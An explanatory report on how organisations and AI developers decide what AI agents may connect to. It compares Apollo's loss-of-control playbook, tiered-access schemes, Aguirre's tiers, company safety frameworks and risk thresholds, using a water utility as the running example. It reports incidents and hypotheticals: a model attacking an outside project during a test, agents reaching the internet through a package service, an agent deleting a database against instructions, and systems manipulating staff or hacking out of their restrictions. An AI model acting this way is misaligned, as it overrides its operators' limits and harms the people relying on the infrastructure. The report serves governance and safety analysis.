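Some of Anthropic's later arrangements limit both users and connections. Organisations in the two higher tiers of the verification programme must control outgoing network traffic, use devices they control, and run background checks. The network traffic condition restricts where data from the work can go, even when the user has passed every check.

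Claude Security restricts access further. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. In Claude Security, Mythos 5 scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack, and a person must approve each patch before it is applied. These restrictions let Anthropic offer the model to many more people without having to trust each of them as much. A thief could still use a list of unpatched flaws, so the customer has to protect the results.

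Vetting users does not stop a model from doing something its user did not want. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during the UK AI Security Institute's July test, even though the Institute is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could find. A test network without internet access would have prevented the attack.

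## Three proposals for deciding what a system may connect to

An organisation that passes a developer's vetting still has to decide what to connect the model to. Suppose a supplier offers a town water utility an agent built on one of the leading models of 2026. The agent could read the plant's sensors and warn of faults. It could also draft work orders that send a maintenance crew to a pump or valve, or change the pumps' settings itself.

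Three proposals would lead the utility to different answers. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research start from where the agent would work and what it could reach from there. Toh and Jain sort AI systems into tiers and restrict who may use each tier. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, grades systems by their combined autonomy, generality and intelligence.

### What a system can do from where it is

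Apollo's work on affordances goes back to 2023, when Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, worked backwards from the effects of an AI system to their causes. The causes include the affordances available to the system, its capabilities and tendencies, its training, and the institutions that oversee its developer. To connect capabilities with affordances, the researchers distinguished between:

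- absolute capabilities, which are everything a system could do if it had any affordances it liked
- contextual capabilities, which are what it can do right now with the affordances it has
- reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

They give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do so by browsing to an online calculator. At the waterworks, an agent that only reads sensors and maintenance records cannot change a pump's settings. But if an engineer has left the controller's password in those records, and the agent's computer is on the same network as the controller, the agent could use the password to change the settings.

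Sharkey and colleagues define affordances to include the number of people and other systems an AI system interacts with. Selling the agent to 500 utilities would therefore increase its affordances even if each utility gave it the same permissions.

Their main recommendation is to audit every proposal to widen a system's affordances, and to do so more thoroughly the more capable the system is and the more it can already reach. The water utility would need a new audit before giving the agent write access, even though the model hadn't changed.

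### Apollo's steps at the waterworks

In the *Loss of Control Playbook* of November 2025, Stix and colleagues turned this idea into a checklist covering deployment context, affordances and permissions.

The utility would begin with the deployment context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and one failure could quickly lead to others because the system is complex or leaves little time to react. They suggest critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. A water supply qualifies, so the utility should work out how a failure could spread. For example, a burst main could leave a hospital without water, or a separate program that schedules the crews might act on the agent's false alarm. AI can still be used in a high-stakes context, though Stix and colleagues would refuse a few uses whatever the benefits, such as direct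 control of nuclear weapons.

For each affordance, the utility asks whether the task needs it, what else the agent could do with it, and whether the agent could talk staff into giving it more. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages someone's email. They remove its internet access because the user can supply any information it needs. They let it archive emails but not delete them, and its calendar shows when the user is free or busy but not the details of appointments.

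The water agent doesn't need the internet either, since the utility can store the equipment manuals locally. The agent can read a copy of the sensor data on a computer with no connection to the pump controller.

Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, so a system gets only those its task requires. The utility also has to weigh the benefit of each permission against the loss of human oversight. Letting an agent draft work orders can weaken oversight even though a supervisor issues them. If the agent drafts 200 orders a day, a supervisor who spends eight hours reviewing them has less than two and a half minutes for each. A crew that follows a bad order will close the wrong valve, with the same result as if a computer had closed it. The utility could reduce this risk by having an engineer check every order that takes equipment out of service.

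Whether the agent needs to change settings depends on its purpose. If the utility wants to save money by running pumps when electricity is cheap, an engineer could approve a plan every evening, and the agent would not need write access. If the pumps need adjusting every few minutes, the agent would need that access. The utility could then limit it to a narrow range of settings, and should refuse the service if the remaining risk outweighs the benefit.

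Stix and colleagues would repeat the whole exercise regularly and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one. Capability therefore still matters in their method, although they don't set a threshold for it.

### Why Apollo set capability thresholds aside

Stix and colleagues accept that a method based on capabilities would be ideal, and developers' safety frameworks mostly work that way. But they object that nobody yet knows which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control. For instance, researchers disagree about whether it would need the ability to copy itself. Even where they agree that a capability matters, they cannot say what level of it is dangerous. Setting a separate threshold for each capability would also miss dangerous combinations.

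The term "loss of control" is itself unclear. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They used those estimates to separate three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Examples are an agent that deleted a company's database against instructions, and one that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.
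- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including one in which AI systems running power grids cause months of blackouts. Stix and colleagues put the cost of that one at about $2.3 trillion.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios end in human extinction.

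They place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. A burst water main in one town would almost certainly count as a deviation, even though it would leave people without water. The same fault in hundreds of towns could count as bounded loss of control.

The scale has a weakness that matters for utilities. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. As a result, the scale cannot properly rate a failure that costs little but is very hard to stop, such as a small water treatment error that nobody can trace. They list such cases as a subject for further research.

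### The state of vulnerability

The checklist is meant for the near future. In the longer run, Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable system has, or could get by itself, enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. People may create this state by connecting more capable systems to more important things, for profit or because a rival has done so. A system may also create it by getting around its restrictions.

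The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction would be enough. Users of GPT-2 and GPT-3 discovered that certain rare strings of text produced bizarre answers. The model explained the word "distribute" when asked what one such string referred to. Such an error is harmless in a chatbot, but if a rare alarm code had the same effect on an agent in charge of pumps, the agent could burst a pipe without being misaligned.

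They conclude that a loss of control would very probably happen eventually, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. Solving misalignment would not remove this risk, so safeguards would have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

But "eventually" could be a very long time, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate any probabilities. If the chance of a loss of control were 10 per cent a year, one would more likely than not happen within seven years. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would take almost 700 years to reach the same odds. The chance could also fall as engineers learn from smaller failures. The argument is a good reason to keep the yearly risk low, but not to believe that disaster is close.

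### Access by tier

Toh and Jain ask who should be able to use a system, and on what terms. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model has three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Capability | Who may use it | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Can be open |
| 2, AI for Exploration | Research, development and business automation | Substantial, but below the frontier | Broad access at the lower end; identified users and monitoring as capability rises | Open or restricted |
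| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most consequential work | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not public |

A system's tier is the highest of four ratings, each from 1 to 3. The ratings cover the system's capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences are in the field where it works, and its declared use together with its safety record. In symbols, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

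The water agent would be in Tier 3 for any of the three jobs because its model is at the frontier, which is enough by itself. Toh and Jain also put any system offered for operational use in critical infrastructure in at least Tier 3. If the agent could change settings without approval, that would be another reason, because a system with delegated authority over outside actions scores 3 on their autonomy scale.

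The utility would therefore need to pass vetting and accept that the model's operator records its use and can revoke its access. The tier would not determine whether the utility should let the agent write to the pump controller. Toh and Jain's model deals more with who may have the agent than with how to connect it.

Taking the highest rating also produces an odd result for small models. Suppose the utility downloads a free Tier 1 model and uses it to watch tank levels. Its capability rates 1 but its use rates 3, so the system is in Tier 3, where the weights should not be public. But the weights are already public, and nobody can recall them. For such systems, regulating the utility's use of the model would make more sense than regulating access to it.

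Toh and Jain also set a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system at all. Below it, they define the widest acceptable access as

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}.

Here X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). R is the expected harm, which depends on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences in the field (D), and the strength of control that remains at that breadth (K). A regulator chooses R_max, the acceptable harm. The formula expresses a sensible idea, that access should widen only until R reaches R_max. But Toh and Jain give no numbers for R or R_max, so a regulator could not yet use the formula to decide a case.

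They take the ceiling from a separate proposal by the SAFE AI Foundation, with which both are affiliated. That proposal would set a safe operating limit by considering AI's behaviour, society, governance and ethics as well as its capability.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, designed the tiers in *Keep the Future Human* to stop companies from building AI that acts by itself and matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, at a broad range of tasks.

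| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
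| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, and proof of controllability, cybersecurity, alignment with human values, resistance to misuse and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above a limit on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limit for RT-4 is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second when the system runs. A computer performing 10²⁰ operations a second would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷. The ban would last until countries agreed to raise the limits.

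According to *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A personal assistant with limited skills may be general and autonomous but unable to do much damage.

Aguirre would also use liability, because courts could act before a new regulator was ready. Companies behind systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm without the victim having to prove fault, and a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used little computing power. A water utility's supplier would then have a strong financial reason to offer a specialised program rather than a general agent.

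An agent built on a leading model of 2026 would very probably be strong in all three properties and would therefore fall in RT-3. Restricting it to reading sensors would not change that, because Aguirre's definition covers what someone could easily make the system do, and an engineer can give an agent write access in a few minutes.

### The three verdicts

| Job | Stix and colleagues | Toh and Jain | Aguirre |
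|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors | Acceptable, with a copy of the data and no route to the controller | Tier 3: acceptable for a vetted utility, with records of use | RT-3: only with an approved safety case |
| Drafting work orders | Acceptable if people check the orders properly | The same | The same |
| Changing settings | Only if the task needs it, and within narrow limits | The same, with autonomy as a further reason for Tier 3 | The same |

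Only Apollo's checklist separates the jobs. The other two proposals treat them alike because they mostly judge the system the supplier is selling.

The difference is clearer if a second supplier offers a narrow program that only adjusts pumps. Aguirre would probably put it in RT-1, where the requirements are light or depend on how the program is used. Stix and colleagues would worry more about this program than about a frontier agent that reads a copy of the sensor data, because only the program could burst a pipe.

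Apollo's answer is better for ordinary accidents at the waterworks because it is based on how the equipment could fail. Aguirre's becomes more convincing if the agent might get out of the position the utility put it in.

### What least privilege costs

A utility that grants an AI system only minimal permissions may get little for its money. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) argues that a system that blocks every action may be safe but is useless, while one that completes every task by any available means cannot be trusted. It proposes judging the whole path an agent takes to a result, including who started the task, which permissions applied at each step, whether a person approved, and what records remain. An agent that read data it had no right to see would fail, even if its answer was right.

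Rules of this kind can depend on the situation. The utility might let the agent slow a pump by up to 5 per cent, require approval to speed one up, and forbid any change while the backup pump is out of service. This would keep much of the benefit of write access. But someone has to write and update the rules, and a small utility may not employ anyone who can.

It also helps to measure the usefulness of each permission separately. Suppose the agent would save $30,000 a year in electricity if it set the pumps itself, and $25,000 if an engineer approved its plan every evening. The write permission is worth $5,000 a year plus the cost of the engineer's time. The utility should compare the extra risk with that sum, not with the $30,000.

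### Permissions that accumulate

Few utilities would give an agent full access on the first day. They might let it read sensors in spring and draft work orders in summer. If the supervisor had approved hundreds of drafts by autumn without finding a mistake, letting the agent make small changes to the pumps would seem a natural next step. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems may manipulate people into giving them more access, but people will also give more access to an honest agent that does good work.

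Each step can seem safe even when the combination isn't. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) examines diagrams in which an arrow means that one capability is enough to make another available. These diagrams cannot show two capabilities that produce a third only when combined. For example, an agent that reads sensors can identify the last working pump, and an agent that drafts work orders can send a crew to take a pump apart. An agent that does both could mix up the pumps and have the crew dismantle the only one that works.

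The number of combinations also grows quickly. An agent with six connections needs six checks if the utility looks at each separately, but there are 57 ways to combine two or more of them. The staff of a small waterworks will not study all 57. It is more realistic to ask what each new connection adds to those the agent already has, as auditors would under the proposal by Sharkey and colleagues. This requires someone to keep a list of the connections, and most people who installed OpenClaw at home had no list and no auditor.

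Tiers are less vulnerable to gradual change before the sale, because the agent gets its grade before anyone connects it to anything. They help very little after the sale.

### Who decides the grade

Assigning a system to the right tier depends on good capability tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that these tests rest on assumptions: that the testers have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions. Sharkey and colleagues add that observing a system's behaviour can prove that it can do something, but can never conclusively prove that it can't.

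Broad definitions leave room for argument too. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, but by 2023 programmers were using software such as AutoGPT to turn language models into agents that worked through tasks by themselves, though not reliably. Whether someone could "easily" make GPT-4 autonomous depends on how much reliability one demands. Developers would have good reason to demand a lot, because so much depends on whether a system is classed as RT-2 or RT-3.

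Toh and Jain consider letting developers grade their own systems, which is fast but unverified, or letting legislators set thresholds, which is authoritative but slow. They prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and would like an international organisation to publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. They admit that the science of evaluation is young and that restricting the best systems concentrates power in fewer hands.

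Apollo's method only partly avoids the problem. Stix and colleagues leave open how to measure whether a context is high-stakes, and which permissions each use strictly requires. But the method has an advantage for utilities, which would have to apply it themselves, because a water engineer can judge what a pump can do to a town much better than what a language model can do to a computer network.

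### Access that nobody granted

A list of permissions describes only the access that people meant to give. Sharkey and colleagues imagined a dangerous system whose only connection was a terminal for talking to researchers. If it were capable enough, it could persuade them to connect it to the internet, so its reachable capabilities would be very large even though its contextual ones were small.

In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents got online through a service for supplying software packages, without having to persuade anyone. Apollo's checklist covers this case in principle, because it classes AI research as high-stakes and operators are supposed to consider every action that an affordance could make possible. But the agents found routes that OpenAI's security team had missed.

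Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may get around the limits they recommend. When they wrote in November 2025, it was reasonable to say that the link between capabilities and loss of control was too poorly understood to set thresholds. The incidents of 2026 have made it clearer that a model good at exploiting software flaws can turn a small amount of access into a large amount. The better a model is at hacking, the less an operator should therefore rely on a list of permissions. The list may be enough for a weak model, but with a model like Astra, the utility would want to send the agent sensor data over a link that physically cannot carry anything back.

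In June 2026 Apollo Research published *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, which traces how automating AI research could lead to a loss of control.

### Taking a connection back

All three proposals are mainly about what to allow. A utility also needs a way to reverse its decision if the agent turns out to be more dangerous than expected. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrow methods from cybersecurity to plan for this. They argue that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that users can make a model more capable afterwards by giving it new tools.

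They describe five kinds of restriction, which a developer can combine. Applied to the water agent, these would be:

- Restricting users: the developer blocks a utility whose account somebody has stolen.
- Limiting frequency: the agent may make only a few changes an hour.
- Removing a feature: the agent can still read sensors but can no longer send commands.
- Forbidding a use: no customer may use the model to control pumps.
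- Shutting the model down for everyone.

The first four matter because a developer whose only option is a complete shutdown will hesitate to use it. They can also spare uninvolved customers, unlike Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

The plan has four stages. To prepare, the developer decides what would trigger a restriction and who may order it, agrees on a fallback with customers, and writes the right to restrict the model into their contracts. The developer then monitors the model, restricts it when necessary, and afterward repairs it and learns from the incident.

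In one imagined case, a company lets customers send its model many more requests an hour. This suddenly makes agents built on the model practical, and some people use them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to another system.

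Exempting approved customers makes sense when the danger comes from other people's misuse. But if the model itself is faulty, the exemption leaves it running where a mistake would do the most harm. The developer needs to know which problem it has before deciding whether to exempt the waterworks, and it may not know in the first hours.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may make companies slow to restrict a profitable product, and their plan excludes open-weight models. In either case, the utility can still cancel the agent's password or unplug its computer from the controller.

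Keep the Future Human is more pessimistic about reversing course. It argues that a deployed system is exceedingly difficult to withdraw and that a finished one creates enormous pressure to use it, so the time to stop is before building it. That may be right for the most capable models. A pump controller is easier to withdraw, provided that somebody can still run the pumps by hand. The utility should practise this before it gives the agent write access, and keep practising afterwards, because the engineers who know how will retire.

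## Company safety frameworks and how their thresholds are set

Large AI developers decide whether a model is safe enough to sell based on documents they wrote themselves, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the testing organisation METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks used capability thresholds.

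### From a harm to a trigger

Developers arrive at a capability threshold by working backwards from a disaster. For an attack on water systems, the steps might go like this:

1. Name a harm. Attackers stop the pumps in hundreds of towns at once.
2. Describe a route to it. The attackers find an unknown flaw in software that many waterworks use, and exploit it everywhere.
3. State the ability that would open the route. Few groups have the specialists for such an attack, so the dangerous ability is doing the specialists' work without them.
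4. Design a test. Testers put a model in an isolated network with comparable software and count how many flaws it can exploit.
5. Set a trigger below the danger level. Suppose the danger begins when a model solves 80 per cent of the exercises. If it could gain 15 points before the next test and another 5 from better tools, the trigger belongs at 60.
6. Attach safeguards. A developer whose model passes the trigger must, for example, vet users or filter requests before releasing it.

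The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern in three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job itself once connected to tools and equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
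| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical, such as Astra, also needs them during development. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company.

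The fifth step leaves the most room for judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company complies with Californian and European law, treats a test score as the least a model can do, because users may later get more out of it with better tools. OpenAI has also classed models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. That caution is sensible, but it means that a model's official level partly reflects how good the tests are. If its tests were poor, an honest company would put its models in the higher class too early, while a company in a hurry would do so too late.

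### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the damage would be immediate or have no workable remedy. Harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger is new if nobody could have caused the same harm on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.

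That threshold is very high. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. If an AI model had caused it, that loss would have been far below the threshold, and even a worldwide loss ten times as large would not have reached it.

The legal document sets a much lower threshold, counting the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The outage's losses would be large enough to count. But the document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that misreads a rare alarm and sets a pump wrongly does not fit well under any of these. OpenAI (2026) also said when it published the document that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

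Holden Karnofsky, whose argument about the number of AI copies came up earlier, has given the fullest public reasons for choosing one threshold over another. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them tripwires, because reaching one triggers a commitment that the developer made in advance. A good tripwire should meet five criteria:

- A plausible account connects the ability with harm to society.
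- Reducing the risk to a low level could be difficult.
- Without such measures, the damage could be very high.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a "substantial" likelihood of costing society more than $10 billion, or a "nontrivial" likelihood of costing more than $100 billion. He doesn't put a number on either likelihood. If substantial meant 10 per cent and nontrivial meant 1 per cent, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion in both cases, so the two thresholds may reflect about the same tolerance for risk.

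These criteria exclude many risks, such as large-scale fraud. AI could make such fraud easier, but the first incidents might lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky ends up with six candidates: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on hacking, one on mass persuasion, and one on the automation of AI research.

Thresholds of this kind cover only risks that are difficult to reduce, which helps explain why they include little about connections. A utility that has not yet connected anything can leave an agent without write access to a pump in minutes and at little cost, so it doesn't need years of preparation. Once 500 utilities have laid off their night shifts, withdrawing the access is slow and expensive, and an advance commitment would have been useful.

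Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Most tests are much easier. A model that fails one is probably harmless, but the developer learns very little if it passes. If a model passed a limit eval, Karnofsky says the developer should assume it may well be dangerous, since no practical way of checking would remain.

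### Connections in the frameworks of four companies

The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 differ in what they cover and how they define a threshold:

| Company and version | Dangers covered | How the company defines its thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research, hacking | Levels of ability, each with required safeguards |
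| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The smallest set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | How far the model helps to bring about a listed catastrophe |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | High and Critical levels of ability |

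Some of this has changed. Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in a later revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Of these four companies, OpenAI wrote connections into its thresholds most directly. Its Critical level in cybersecurity refers to a model equipped with tools, and in biology a model can reach Critical because someone could connect it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI also lists attacks on industrial systems among the possible results of Critical hacking ability. But these thresholds depend on what a model could do if connected, so a biology model that could run a whole laboratory would be Critical even if nobody had ever connected it to one.

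Anthropic's lower level for weapons depends on whether the model could help people with a basic technical education, and its higher level on whether it could help moderately funded state programmes. Google DeepMind's first level for such weapons depends on how much additional harm people with limited resources could do. Meta lists scenarios such as an automated break-in at a company whose computers have every security update. At its Critical level, Meta restricts access to a small number of experts, but this restriction does not determine what they may connect the model to.

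Infrastructure appears in these thresholds mainly as a target of attacks. xAI, for example, aims to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure that kill more than a hundred people or cost over $1 billion. A threshold for hacking ability would not cover a power company that buys a model and lets it control its equipment. Of the twelve companies, NVIDIA came closest to addressing this problem, because it bases a model's risk category on intended use and level of autonomy as well as capability.

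Several companies have also reserved the right to relax their standards if competitors don't keep up. Meta's Critical threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same ability might not reach it. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released something equally dangerous without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. This reasoning works for a recipe that is already public, but it works badly for connections to equipment such as pumps, because a second careless supplier puts more equipment in danger.

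### Starting from the risk

A developer could instead start with the amount of harm it is willing to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, took this idea from older industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

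Such limits can also depend on location. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they could affect vulnerable people, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons. Under a similar rule, an AI system would face a stricter limit on a pump that supplies a hospital than on one that feeds a park fountain, a difference that no threshold based on the model's ability can capture.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting limits on risk. Companies would have to act on their risk estimates. A company that set a limit in advance would find it harder to call the risk acceptable once a profitable model was ready. Safety money would go where it reduces the most harm. Developers could also replace older safeguards with newer ones, as long as the risk stayed under the limit.

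Koessler and colleagues' main objection to their own idea is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. One copy of a system would have to run for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so nobody can confirm the aviation figure by observation alone. Aircraft engineers can calculate it from the known failure rates of parts, but a language model has no such parts. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Choosing the limit also means weighing benefits to some people against harm to others, and they think regulators have more right to do that than companies.

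Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company combine the two kinds of threshold by setting a risk threshold, working out which abilities would push the risk above it, and making those abilities its capability thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mostly on capability tests, which are easier to run. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues add that companies should not base decisions automatically on either kind of threshold.

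### Which connections fit under a limit

In theory, the same method can sort connections. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the water agent serves a town of 20,000 customers. Through any one connection, its model makes a harmful mistake once in 50 years on average, a chance of 0.02 a year. Losing water costs each affected customer $100, and the utility tolerates an expected loss of $1,000 a year.

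The expected loss from a connection is the chance of a fault, multiplied by the number of customers that a fault can reach through it, multiplied by the cost per customer:

| Connection | Customers affected by a fault, on average | Expected loss a year | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering engineers' questions | 50 | $100 | Yes |
| Reading a copy of the sensor data | 200 | $400 | Yes |
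| Drafting work orders that an engineer checks | 300 | $600 | Yes |
| Changing one pump within a narrow range | 1,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Changing any pump | 20,000 | $40,000 | No |

Each of the first three connections passes on its own, but an agent with all three has an expected loss of $1,100, which is over the $1,000 limit. The utility would have to apply the limit to the whole set of connections or divide it among them beforehand.

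Safeguards can bring a connection under the limit. If a mechanical relief valve prevented three-quarters of the damage from a wrong pump setting, the figure in the fourth row would fall to $500. The utility could then allow that connection if it gave up some of the others.

If a better model makes a quarter as many mistakes, the fourth row of the table also falls to $500 without a valve. But the model may also be better at hacking. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of getting from the computer with the sensor data to the pump controller and shutting off the town's supply. That alone adds $2,000 a year (0.001 × 20,000 × $100), so the utility should no longer let the agent read the data on that computer. A chance of one in 2,000 would use up the whole allowance. The developer could look for the level of hacking skill at which an escape becomes that likely and make it a capability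 threshold, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

Nobody knows whether the chance of a fault is 0.02 or 0.2, and at 0.2 only the first row would stay within the limit, with no margin. The order of the rows is much more reliable. As long as the chance is about the same for each connection, the order depends on how many customers a fault can reach and what it costs them, and the utility's own engineers can estimate both. They could therefore decide which connection to grant last without knowing how often the model fails.

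The calculation also leaves out other towns. If 500 utilities of this size let the same model change any pump, and a single fault hits them all, the loss is $1 billion at once. The average loss for each utility is still $40,000 a year, so a developer or a regulator would have to set a second limit for the total loss.

### What outsiders found in the frameworks

Hardly any company does this sort of arithmetic in its published framework. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 per cent for moderate detail with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that counted equally: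 identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that matched the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a large part of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what their rivals already do.

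No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, as Koessler and colleagues had asked a year and a half earlier. OpenAI scored 10 per cent on that criterion because it defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say how likely such harm could be before it became unacceptable. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get around them succeed. Such a target would have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026.

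Scores for clearly defined containment measures varied more than any others in the treatment of risk:

| Company | Score for containment measures |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74 per cent |
| Microsoft | 49 per cent |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 40 per cent each |
| Meta | 10 per cent |
| xAI and Naver | 0 per cent |

Stelling and colleagues use "containment" narrowly, to mean information security that stops a thief from stealing the model or the model from copying itself out. Amazon scored well largely because it described its security in nearly three pages, including its encryption standards. A company could score 100 per cent on this measure without limiting what its model may connect to, including physical infrastructure such as pumps.

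The assessment covers what companies promised in these documents, and their practice may be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. OpenAI later cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training, although its framework had not required this for models below Critical. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge the quality of the commitments, so a company could earn points for a threshold it had set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which ranked third in the assessment.

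A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company's models are dangerous, but better evidence that outsiders cannot predict what the company will do. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" where a customer would want to know whether the company will stop. Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had the clearest commitments to halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and even they scored only 50 per cent.

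### A shared limit measured by perplexity

When each company sets its own thresholds, a cautious company may lose business to a careless one. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that all the leading developers would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

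*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles for such limits. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

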